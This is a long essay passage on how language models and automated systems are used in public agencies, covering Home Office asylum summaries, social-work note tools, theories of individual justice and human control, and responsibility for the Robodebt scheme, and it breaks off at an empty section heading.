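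Even a better model would have to determine what counts as work on a service plan, which people disagreed about. One plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but their caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them to arrange visits with the children. Moon's colleagues at the agency said that managers might not count this as work on the plan, because it was outside the caseworker's job, but that it might count because such help builds trust with families. In the longest cases, new troubles such as a parent's house arrest made the plan out of date, so a caseworker who rightly dealt with them would appear to be neglecting the plan. A model that has to output yes or no settles such disagreements without showing that they exist.

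### Asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office, which decides British asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. In a 2024 pilot, officials with the tool took roughly 49 minutes to review a transcript, 23 minutes (32 per cent) less than a comparison group, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A second tool, which searches policy information about claimants' countries, saved 37 minutes a case. Officials logged these times themselves. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without the tools.

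The finding on quality offers limited reassurance because the pilot tested decisions made with summaries that had already passed a check. Specialists read each summary before officials saw it and withheld the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Since April 2026 all asylum caseworkers have had the tool, and specialists have checked only a small sample of summaries.

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, about 0.3 per cent of the estimated number of cases, and 22 per cent failed. At a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed, equal to 15 per cent of the whole sample. It is unclear whether the tool has got worse since the pilot, because the specialists may have applied a different standard.

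The current standard also seems too lenient about omissions. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that a summary fails if it does not help orient the official or is factually inconsistent. Specialists also score it on whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on that alone cannot make it fail, so a summary could omit an arrest and still pass.

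In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, replies that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead. This is slightly overstated, because people read faster when they already know the outline, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the Home Office did not publish how much of each transcript officials read, and the pilot's summaries had no references to help them find a passage.

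Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them it exists, even though they are the people most likely to notice what is missing. The campaign group behind the investigation, Open Rights Group, wants the Home Office to suspend both tools (*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*). It also found that monthly decisions since April were about 42 per cent below the same period in 2025. Staffing or policy could explain the fall, so it does not show that the tools slowed decisions, but the time saved per case has not yet produced more of them.

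Both tools use GPT-4o, another 2024 model, and its errors will affect claimants until the Home Office replaces it. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, and the Home Office could test this by running one on the 203 transcripts whose summaries it has already checked.

### Time saved and changes made

Social workers report larger savings. Those in a pilot of 20 staff said they saved about 11 hours a week, according to Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*. In Dumfries and Galloway, in Scotland, service director Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that staff in the pilot team saved up to nine. People who like a tool may overestimate how much it helps, so Somerset's self-reported figure may be too high. The Ministry of Justice's total for probation, more than 160,000 hours, assumes a saving of ten minutes per meeting. Solicitor News'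 *Justice transcribe data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* notes that the ministry called this calculation illustrative and did not account for the quality of the summaries.

The benefit also depends on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with a generative AI tool did a document task 34 per cent faster and 17 per cent better than a control group. On a data task, they did 12 per cent worse and saved no time, although current models are much better at such work.

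Supporters hope that officials will spend the saved time with people. Many social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they did so, and that they paid more attention in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. But in Swindon, assessment conversations fell from 90 minutes to 35, while time spent on follow-up notes fell from four hours to one and a half, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. The longer conversations may have included a lot of typing, but a frightened or confused person may need the extra time. Managers also decide how to use the saved time. Morgan refused to use it to give social workers more cases, and said that some other areas had done so.

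None of these evaluations gives the share of a draft that officials changed. Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every note. Elsewhere, some social workers told the institute that they skimmed a draft for two minutes, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. The closest measurement comes from medicine. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed an estimated 8 per cent of the content of 24 AI drafts and reported no significant time saving, since they still had to verify everything. People with less responsibility for the text may check much less. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that job applicants finalised over 75 per cent of AI-written cover letters within a minute.

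Officials may rarely edit the drafts because the drafts are good or because nobody reads them properly. To tell which, an agency would have to plant errors in some drafts and see whether officials correct them, as it can with recommendations. It should at least keep each draft with the signed version, which costs almost nothing and shows what the official changed.

### Skill and sameness

Social workers work out what they think partly by writing it down, so those who stop writing may get worse at assessing people, though using the tool could also make them better at it. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), some social service workers said they could simply "copy and paste" the tool's reports, but one said the way it categorised a client's problems pushed them to "think more". A trainee who has always started from a draft may not have a view of their own to compare with it, as an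 experienced worker does. The same concern applies to new intake staff who have always had a score.

Hardly anyone has studied what happens when a system writes the case notes or the draft decision. Bruff said that councils mostly evaluate efficiency, and that nobody yet understands what it means for social workers to go from writing records to checking them. Each year, an agency could have trainees write some assessments without the tool and have these graded by senior staff who don't know how much each trainee normally uses it.

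Drafts from one model may also make different families sound alike. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check that records are personal to the child and do not look as though AI wrote them. The check discourages stock phrases, but it also makes it harder for later readers to tell that a model wrote the first version. A label on the record would let a court or a new caseworker take that into account.

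In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Goldsmith predicts that officials will spend "less time typing and more time judging". Families may benefit from fuller records. Morgan points out that adults who had social workers as children come back to read their files, and believes they will now find more of their own experience there. But the traceable records that Goldsmith wants would show who approved a text, not who thought of its reasons, unless the agency also kept the official's own notes.

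Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, asked carers in England to judge an imagined needs assessment. The carers rated it much lower when the description didn't mention a social worker checking the AI's summary. They rated an assessment with a checked summary higher than one with handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The description didn't say how thorough the check was, so it could have meant a quick skim.

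## What it takes to judge a person's case on its merits

Legal philosophers have long shared the concern of the carers who thought AI notes did less to present a person as more than a case. Individual justice requires officials to judge each case on its own merits, and not only by its likeness to past cases. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. If that is right, an agency would still need officials however accurate its software became.

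Binns separates individual justice from consistency, which requires treating like cases alike, and from non-discrimination. An office that handles benefit claims can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose it refuses every claim that arrives after the deadline. It is consistent, and it doesn't discriminate if no group tends to be later than others. But it is unjust to a woman who was unconscious in hospital on the last day. Suppose instead that the office interviews every late claimant and lets each official decide as she thinks best. Everyone gets individual attention, but two people with the same excuse may get different answers.

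A predictive model resembles the first office, however many facts it uses. It scores a person according to what happened to earlier people with similar records. Using 200 facts instead of 20 narrows the group with which the person is compared, but everyone with the same 200 facts still gets the same score, and no other fact can change it.

Agencies might therefore use software for consistency and officials for individual justice. Binns identifies two difficulties with combining them. An official who makes an exception for one person may make the agency less consistent. And if officials look at only some cases, only some people get individual justice.

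*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) explains why it is hard to send the exceptional cases to officials and leave the ordinary ones to the software. An agency can derive many different rules from data for the same purpose, each with its own exceptions, and if it could identify the exceptions in advance, it would already have corrected the rule. A system that refers cases to officials when the model is uncertain would miss the woman in hospital if her file looked like any other late claim.

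The office could let anybody ask for an official to judge their case, but not everybody will. Suppose 200 people have a good excuse that isn't in their files, and half of them have an adviser. If 60 of those with an adviser ask and only 15 of the others do, people with an adviser are four times as likely to get a judgement on the merits. The office could narrow this gap by inviting every claimant to explain before it refuses their claim.

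### Officials generalise too

Nobody can judge a case without generalising. An official who thinks a broken boiler matters more in a home with a baby is relying on what she knows about how cold affects babies. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated how far judges follow general rules of their own in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* They studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who chose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond and requiring a secured bond, for which the defendant has to find money.

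For most magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending cases could predict at least 85 per cent of decisions. But a rule that always predicted refusal would have done almost as well overall, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases. The researchers had also excluded the decisions that no good rule could predict, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of cases, depending on the magistrate.

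The differences between magistrates are more troubling. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed in only about 55 per cent of cases. Two of them disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The 55 per cent probably doesn't describe typical cases, because magistrates who refuse four people in five would agree more often than that by chance. Still, a defendant whose result depends on which magistrate is sitting has not been judged on the merits in any useful sense.

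The decisions that the researchers set aside offer some support for Binns. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records and charging forms for a sample of them. Each involved an error in the data or the forms, charges from outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the data did not include. So magistrates seem to follow habits most of the time but depart from them when they learn something unusual. They may not depart in the right direction, though, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city used such information badly.

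Individual justice is more plausible if it means being open to a fact that nobody planned for and willing to reconsider the usual answer because of it. But software can now do this too. A current language model can, for example, read a letter about a hospital stay and explain why it bears on a missed deadline. Anyone who still holds that only people can do individual justice needs a reason other than that software works from narrow data.

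### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no such reason that would justify a general right to a human decision. He argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. Preferring people can therefore lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective model for finding defective water pipes because residents objected, and then found far fewer bad pipes.

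Huq also doubts that people treat applicants with more dignity. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may go through an applicant's failings aloud, take a dislike to the applicant and decide in a few minutes. A machine's impersonality might be easier to bear. He adds that the wish to deal with a person may fade as people get used to machines. Coglianese, a law professor who largely agrees, goes further in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), suggesting that people may one day demand decisions by machines. He cites eBay, where customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Unlike eBay customers, however, a parent under investigation by a child-protection office cannot go elsewhere.

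The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that the question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it made a mistake about Taylor. Criminal trials also convict some innocent people, and we accept this. The agency might prevent more errors by spending money on testing the system instead of reviewing single cases.

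This is a good argument about what to fund first, but it offers Taylor too little. Accepting that trials will sometimes go wrong is not a reason to abolish appeals. Testing can show that a system is wrong about 3 per cent of applicants without showing which ones, and Taylor knew that she was one of them. An agency that lets people point out errors gets information that its tests lack, often just by reading a letter. Taylor's case requires a way to correct the record, but it does not require a person to make every decision, and software could do part of the correcting.

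Huq himself thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little historical data, where nobody can measure the outcome that matters, or where a decision has an ethical component. In other cases, he would replace the right to a human decision with "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that rests on sound data and respects privacy, equality and fair procedure. These limits rule out machine decisions in much of child protection, so he disagrees with Binns about such cases less than his title might suggest.

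### Prediction and blame

Some decisions are about what a person did, and for these a statistic is a poor substitute for evidence about that person. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, asks us to imagine a concert at which 99 per cent of the audience did not buy a ticket. One man bought a ticket, but the authorities prosecute him because the statistic makes it likely that he didn't. His choice to obey the law makes no difference to how the law treats him. Geddes argues that predictive tools have a similar effect when they replace knowledge of a person's intentions with data on what that person's statistical peers have done.

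Huq accepts part of this. If officials punished people for belonging to a group with a high rate of offending, its members would have no reason to behave well. He calls this a loss to the state, which wants to deter offences, and doubts that the individual can complain about it. But the concertgoer surely has a complaint of his own, since he paid for a ticket and is being punished for what other people did.

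A benefit office may therefore use a score to predict where errors are likely and choose which claims to check, but it should not treat the score as evidence that a particular claimant lied. The Dutch tax authority's findings of "intent or gross negligence" needed evidence about what each parent knew and did. Gathering individual evidence does not always require an official, however. At the concert, a ticket scanner could supply it as well as an usher. An official becomes more useful when the evidence has to establish what somebody understood or intended.

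### The dispositions of officials

Officials also differ in their attitude to the people they serve. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2017) draws on eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency. The season for help with heating costs was starting, and the agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments. On his first morning, he had to turn people away, many of whom had taken time off work. When a father with two screaming children shouted at him, Zacka felt an impulse to drop everything and help, then an impulse to put the man in his place. Instead, he stared blankly, said he was just doing his job and moved on.

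He develops these impulses into three ways officials go wrong, by becoming caregivers absorbed by one client's needs, enforcers preoccupied with discipline, or indifferent processors of cases. Agencies need officials with enough moral sense to interpret vague rules and balance competing demands, but the pressure of the work gradually wears it down. A few hours after Zacka told himself he was powerless, a case manager said he could send her anyone he thought needed to see her. He had the discretion to help somebody all along, or at least could have found out by asking, but indifference had kept him from looking for it.

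Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems in public agencies are often better compared to street-level bureaucrats than to neutral instruments, and that they often act like indifferent bureaucrats. A system that closes a file at the deadline treats the woman in hospital as Zacka treated the shouting father, but it does not reconsider afterwards, as he did that afternoon.

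Indifference has advantages. The Dutch official who refused a grant because a student came by car was not indifferent, nor were the Boston clerks who lost the files of tenants they disliked. Software does not get tired or angry. Its indifference is also partly a design choice, since agencies can give a language model a warmer manner and tell it to look for reasons to help.

Vredenburgh's second concern, that AI makes an agency's moral dispositions too uniform, is harder to answer in this way. A strict official and a generous one in the same office may each notice what the other overlooks. The strict one may see that helping a persistent client keeps ten quiet ones waiting, and the generous one may see that a client who missed three appointments is ill. If they talk to each other, both may decide better. An agency that runs every case through the same model loses the benefit of these different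 views.

When each case goes to one official, and some officials are strict and others generous, the outcome depends on who gets the case, as it did for the Harris County defendants. Variety becomes useful when people with different dispositions discuss the same case, as the Colorado child-protection teams did, or when a second official hears an appeal. An agency could also instruct one model to argue for a claimant and another to argue against her, and give both arguments to an official. This might recover some of the variety, though the agency would still have to choose who settles the disagreement.

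### Like cases with unlike histories

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that software can fail even at treating like cases alike, which it ought to be good at, because somebody first has to decide which cases are alike.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe a mortgage lender whose model accurately predicts who will repay and treats everyone with the same risk in the same way. Three applications carry the same risk. One is from a single mother with gaps in her career because she could not find affordable childcare. Another is from a couple in a district that suffered from racist lending policies and still has underfunded schools. The third is from someone who has suffered no comparable injustice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach consider it unjust to treat these applicants alike because an unfair society produced the mother's risk and the couple's, and refusing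 them a loan makes their disadvantage worse. More accurate predictions would not help, since the predictions remain accurate for as long as the injustice lasts.

A public agency has more ways to respond to a high risk score than a lender, who could argue that granting a loan people cannot repay does them no favour. Suppose two children have the same high score, one because a parent drinks and the other because the family lives in a damp, overcrowded flat that the council has failed to repair. The score may be right about both, but the council can make the second child safer by repairing the flat or rehousing the family. Removing the child instead would punish the parents for the council's own neglect. An official who looked only at the score would miss this difference and treat the two families alike.

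Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that such comparisons need a capacity for deliberation that only people have. They ask officials not to jump to conclusions from a score and to gather more information when they are unsure what it means. They also want designers to take account of injustice when they build the system, and much of the deliberation could happen then. A council could decide, for instance, to send reports about damp housing to the repairs department first. This would be fairer than leaving each official to estimate how much injustice a family has suffered, because their estimates would differ and some officials would be more sympathetic to families like their own. The official would still have to notice when the policy did not fit, such as when a parent drinks and the flat is also damp.

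### Why an office owes reasons and a hearing

A claimant who knows why an office refused her can correct a factual error or find the rule that the office misread. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that AI could make this easier by replacing standard refusal letters with individual explanations at little cost, which would help people spot mistakes and focus their appeals on what is in dispute.

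Reasons also bind the office that gives them. If it tells a man that a fortnight in hospital does not excuse a late claim, it has to tell the next person with a fortnight's stay the same thing, or explain the difference. Giving him a reason also treats him as somebody who can understand and answer an argument. Huq quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who calls giving reasons "a way of opening a conversation rather than forestalling one".

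A hearing lets the person take part in that conversation before the decision is final. The claimant often knows things that the office does not, and may know which of them matter. Some lawyers think a hearing is valuable even when it cannot change the result, but Huq is sceptical, because criminal defendants mostly take part through their lawyers and many find the court as baffling as any algorithm. He is right that merely being present is worth little. The point of a hearing is to put one's account to somebody able and willing to change the decision, and a five-minute bail hearing before a judge may not provide this.

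Huq also observes that states often act without giving reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street or when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that algorithmic decisions do have reasons, namely the designers' reasons for choosing the target and the data. But those reasons justify the rule, and the claimant wants to know whether the office applied it correctly to her. The fact that states often act without giving reasons is also a weak argument for letting them do so more often.

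### Whose reasons?

Lawyers disagree about whether a decision made by computer needs anything beyond a well-reasoned letter. Some would hold machines to the same standard as officials, requiring the letter to state the law, the important facts and the connection between them. They argue that an agency should not have to publish its model's arithmetic, because nobody asks an official to describe what went on in her brain. Coglianese similarly notes that the legal duty to explain is flexible and varies with the decision. One proposal would permit automated decisions only if a reader could not immediately tell them from an official's. Language models can now easily write such letters, so this would test the style of the writing more than the truth of the explanation. As with the letter refusing the widower help, the stated reasons might have had no influence on the result.

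Others think that the official must herself have decided for the reason that the letter gives. Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits would make this difficult. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the state wanted an AI tool to analyse hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling, which would cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed with the recommendation would sign it. Unless she had conducted the hearing herself, she could hardly read the transcript in five minutes, let alone form a view independent of the recommendation.

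The more discretion an official has, the more it matters whether she believes the reasons she gives. If an office refuses a pension because the applicant is two years too young, the reason is in the statute and anyone can check it, so it makes little difference whether an official believes it. But if the law lets the office accept a late claim for "good cause", the statute does not settle whether caring for a dying father counts. Somebody has to decide, and the decision letter is honest only if it gives the reason for that choice. The same standard of explanation can therefore serve for people and machines in routine cases, while discretionary refusals need an official who accepts the reasons given.

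### How people judge such decisions

People who face these decisions have similar concerns. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how people judge algorithmic decisions. Participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. No style of explanation was clearly best, and the style mattered mainly when participants could compare several, which someone with a single refusal letter cannot do.

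Most research compares human decisions with automated ones, and participants usually consider the human decisions fairer. Fewer studies examine hybrid decisions, and their results are mixed. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to imagine a city looking for illegal holiday rentals, either with software alone or with software and an official. Participants thought the software and official together were more able and more benevolent than the software alone, and those who saw the decision-maker as able and honest also tended to see the process as fair. Two earlier studies had found no significant difference in perceived fairness between hybrid and fully automated decisions. In those studies the official merely supervised the system, checking either every decision or only those the system was uncertain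 about.

These are reactions to imagined cases, and an official who does nothing useful could reassure people. An agency should still want to know whether people feel fairly treated, because those who don't may stop cooperating or give up claims they are entitled to.

### A test for where human judgement is needed

*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* would keep decisions under human control when they implicate "fairness, equity, or rights". That test covers almost everything a benefit office does, including arithmetic. The arguments for individual justice suggest a narrower one. An official should judge a case herself if any of the five conditions in the table holds.

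| Condition | A late benefit claim | A child's removal from home |
|---|---|---|
| Important facts are missing from the record | Sometimes, such as an unrecorded hospital stay | Nearly always, such as how the child behaves around the parents |
| Values conflict and the law has not ranked them | Occasionally, when "good cause" is open to dispute | Always, because safety and family life both matter |
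| No earlier case is a good guide | Rarely, such as after a flood | Often, because families' troubles combine in unusual ways |
| The office owes the person a hearing | Before it refuses | Before removal, or soon afterwards in an emergency |
| The law leaves room for mercy | Only if the law allows late claims | Sometimes, if the child will be safe |

Two of these conditions depend partly on what software can do. A language model can ask a claimant what happened and add the answer to the record, and it can suggest which earlier cases resemble a new one. As models improve, fewer cases will need an official on these grounds. Conflicts of value still call for an official because the legislature left the choice to the agency, and a person should make that choice knowingly rather than leave it to whatever weighting the model learned. This is a stronger reason than the one Huq gave in 2020, that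 machines could not make ethical decisions in the foreseeable future, because language models can already set out both sides of such a conflict, often well.

Mercy also needs an official. Where the law permits leniency, a person can reasonably expect somebody to consider it, even if, as Huq objects, nobody can have a right to mercy because it is by definition more than a person is entitled to. Software can apply a standing exception, such as "waive the first late claim", but this is only a milder rule. The New York district attorney who charged methadone patients with lesser crimes was responding to people for whom the drug law had been too harsh.

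Most late claims need very little judgement. Suppose the law sets a deadline of one month and allows a late claim for good cause. Software can compare the dates, accept everyone who was on time and accept late claimants whose hospital records cover the whole month. It should prompt everyone else for a reason before refusing their claims. If a claimant gives no reason after a reminder, the software can refuse the claim, as long as she can still reopen it. If she writes that she was looking after her dying father and had stopped opening her post, an official should read the letter, talk to her if necessary and decide. Once officials have accepted several such excuses, the agency can turn their decisions into a rule, so that later claimants in the same position need not wait for an official. If the law allowed no late claims for any reason, an official could not excuse lateness, and objections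 would have to go to the legislature.

A decision to remove a child meets nearly all the conditions every time. The record may list three earlier reports and a parent's arrest, but somebody has to visit to learn whether the child is frightened, whether the parent has stopped drinking and whether an aunt down the road could help. The parents must be able to answer the allegations, and a child who is old enough should have a say. In an emergency, the office may have to remove the child first and hear the family within days. Software can still summarise the history and estimate the danger, and officials should take a good estimate seriously because software often predicts better than they do. But the estimate cannot settle whether a mother who has relapsed once should get another chance with a nurse visiting every day. Mercy towards her has to stop where it would harm the child. An official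 cannot weigh all of this in twelve minutes, so an agency that reserves the decision for people also has to give them enough time to make it.

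## Who answers for a shared decision

Suppose a benefit office stops a woman's rent money because its software has confused her with someone with the same name and birthday who has just started a full-time job. An official approves the stop after two minutes, and the woman loses her flat before anyone notices the mistake. If she asks who is responsible, she may be asking who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who has to explain it, or who has to put it right.

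The official did not open her file, which gave a different address from the other woman's. A manager had set a target that left about two minutes for each case. A designer at the agency had let the software match people by name and birthday alone. The supplier knew from its tests that this sometimes mistook one person for another, but mentioned it only in an appendix. The minister had promised savings and knew nothing about the matching rule.

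| | Part in causing the harm | Blame | Has to explain | Has to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Approved the match | Little, if she had no time to open the file | Why she approved it | Reopens the case |
| Manager | Set the target | Considerable, if staff had said they couldn't check at that speed | Why the target was so high | Looks for other people with the same problem |
| Designer | Left addresses out of the match | Considerable, since the addresses were available | How the rule works | Corrects the rule |
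| Supplier | Played down the test results | Considerable, if it meant to hide them | What the tests found | Fixes the software and pays what the contract requires |
| Minister | Promised the savings | None, unless she ignored warnings | The whole programme, to parliament | Finds the money for compensation |

All five helped to cause the harm, but a person is to blame only if she knew or should have known that something was wrong and could have acted differently. The duty to explain comes with a position, so the minister has to answer parliament's questions even if she did nothing wrong. Blameless people may also have to help repair the harm. The office should restore the rent money at once and argue with the supplier later, although managers may hesitate for fear that paying will look like an admission of guilt.

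### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a public decision when so many officials contribute to it. He rejects two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. The minister may have had no way of knowing about the matching rule, and if everybody is equally guilty, the designer who left out the addresses has no more reason to change than the receptionist.

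Thompson would instead look at each person separately, asking whether her actions or omissions contributed to the result and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses her only if nobody could have expected her to know better. The fact that somebody else would have done the same thing if she had refused does not excuse her. The shares of blame do not have to add up to 100 per cent, so a finding against the designer does not make the manager less to blame.

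An inquiry of this kind may still find nobody seriously at fault, even though the woman has lost her flat. The designer may have expected officials to check addresses, while the manager reasonably believed that the software had already done so. An agency can reduce this risk by naming one person, before the system starts, who must know how its parts fit together and has the power to switch it off. That person would not deserve all the blame for a failure, but would be responsible for the connection between software and targets.

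### The person nearest the machine

Inquiries are often less careful than Thompson would like. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator with little control over a complex system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the system had sent a command to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

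An official who approves an algorithm's recommendations can be blamed for its mistakes because her name is on the decision. Green, for example, criticizes the Detroit police chief who blamed his investigators for a bad facial recognition match. But following a recommendation can also protect an official, such as a judge, from blame.

Sometimes the nearest person does deserve the blame, such as an official who approves everything so that she can go home early. An inquiry could test this by giving several of her colleagues the same file, screen and two minutes. If most of them also approve the match, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job. This defence differs from the excuse Thompson rejects because it concerns whether she could reasonably have noticed the error, not whether her refusal would have made a difference.

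### What it takes to control a system

The official could have pressed "reject", but it would be odd to say that she controlled the system. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for such control, neither of which depends on a button. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second is that its results can be traced back to at least one person who designed or operates it, understood what it could do, and accepted moral responsibility for it. They had weapons and self-driving cars in mind, but the conditions apply to offices too.

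The benefit software fails at tracking because nothing in the process responded to the different address, which was a good reason not to stop the rent money. Having an official spend two minutes on the case does not fix this. Software that compared addresses and asked the woman about any doubtful match would be under better human control, even if no official looked at most cases. The theory is therefore more demanding than a rule that an official must approve each decision, though in some offices it is cheaper to satisfy.

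The difficult part is deciding which human reasons count. A minister may want savings, an official may want to avoid complaints, and the claimant wants her rent paid. A system could follow the minister's wishes perfectly and still ruin people. For a public body, the reasons must at least include the legal conditions for the benefit, because no minister can override those with a savings target.

*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (Young, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2021) builds on Guy Adams and Danny Balfour's theory of how professionals can take part in terrible acts while conscientiously doing their jobs. A large organisation divides its work into small technical tasks, so someone who formats a data file may never meet the person it hurts. AI can add to this distance. It may replace the clerk who would have noticed that a letter was absurd, and it presents a disputed judgement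 as a number that the next office treats as a fact. Managers may also buy a system whose quality they cannot assess and whose workings they cannot then observe. Young and colleagues think AI could reduce the danger in some cases, which seems plausible if, for example, it reveals a pattern of harm that no single official would see.

Their argument is theoretical, and a guilty official might use it as an excuse. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of it, because investigators spent years establishing who knew what.

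### How Robodebt created false debts

The programme popularly known as Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, ostensibly to recover overpaid benefits. Its method was simple enough to do by hand. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that the system took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

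For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose his job, and claim benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting that he had no earnings while claiming. His income for the year is A$26,000. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, that comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes his truthful reports look false.

Suppose the benefit rules are simpler than those in Australian law. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. At an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, the benefit would be A$50. The office paid the man A$500, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though he owes nothing.

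The next table compares him with two other people who also earned A$26,000 that year.

| Earnings | When the person claimed | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit after averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 every fortnight | All year | A$1,300 | A$1,300 | None |
| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | While out of work | A$6,500 | A$650 | A$5,850 |
| A$1,600 and A$400 in alternate fortnights | All year | A$4,550 | A$1,300 | A$3,250 |

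Averaging works for the person with a steady wage, who is also less likely to need benefits. It is inaccurate for the third person, who gets no benefit in a good fortnight and A$350 in a bad one, because it makes every fortnight look fairly good. The method was therefore least accurate for people with casual or seasonal work.

Human checks could have caught these errors. Before Robodebt, staff at Centrelink, the federal benefits service, used their legal powers to obtain payslips or bank statements for the claimant. According to APSC, Robodebt required claimants to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't, the system applied the averaged figure, even if they had never received its letter. Claimants could be given a debt because paperwork was missing, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

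By Christmas 2016 the Robodebt scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some went without food, and the scheme contributed to several suicides. Centrelink took A$11,500 from one mother's bank account without warning after she had agreed to a payment plan. She told the news agency AAP that she then could not afford medical care for her daughter (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026).

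The royal commission that later investigated the scheme called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The commission was right, but an official required to apply the same formula would have created the same debts more slowly. Claimants lost somebody with the power and the time to look for a payslip. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the scheme responded readily to the government's wish for savings but hardly at all to evidence of what people had earned.

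### The warnings

Several people saw the problem early. While the proposal was still taking shape, an official drafted an email saying that it fundamentally changed how the benefit system assessed income and that existing law did not support it. Somebody later toned down the wording, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that the department was asking staff to ignore evidence that people had no debt, and so "to commit a fraudulent act". That December, the tax office raised concerns about the use of its data. The scheme continued for almost three more years, until the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019.

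Taylor could see individual files, which made the error obvious to her. Some people with more power did not see as much, because colleagues kept information from them. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, repeatedly refused to share even basic information with the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy. APSC also found that officials had probably withheld contentious facts from junior staff who were preparing briefings for ministers, although these staff usually had the most technical expertise. When a senior official did not answer an email about a problem, junior staff sometimes assumed that she knew about it and approved.

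This fits the argument of Young and colleagues quite well. When APSC's investigators asked officials to reflect on the ethics of the scheme, they found that few had actively considered them at the time. Many pointed instead to their security clearances and to purchases that had passed an audit. But the anti-corruption commission eventually found that two senior officials had intentionally misled others about the scheme, and Taylor's emails show that an ordinary employee could recognise the harm from her desk. Divided work explains why many people did not look closely at the scheme, but it does not explain why others ignored the people who had.

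### Who answered for Robodebt

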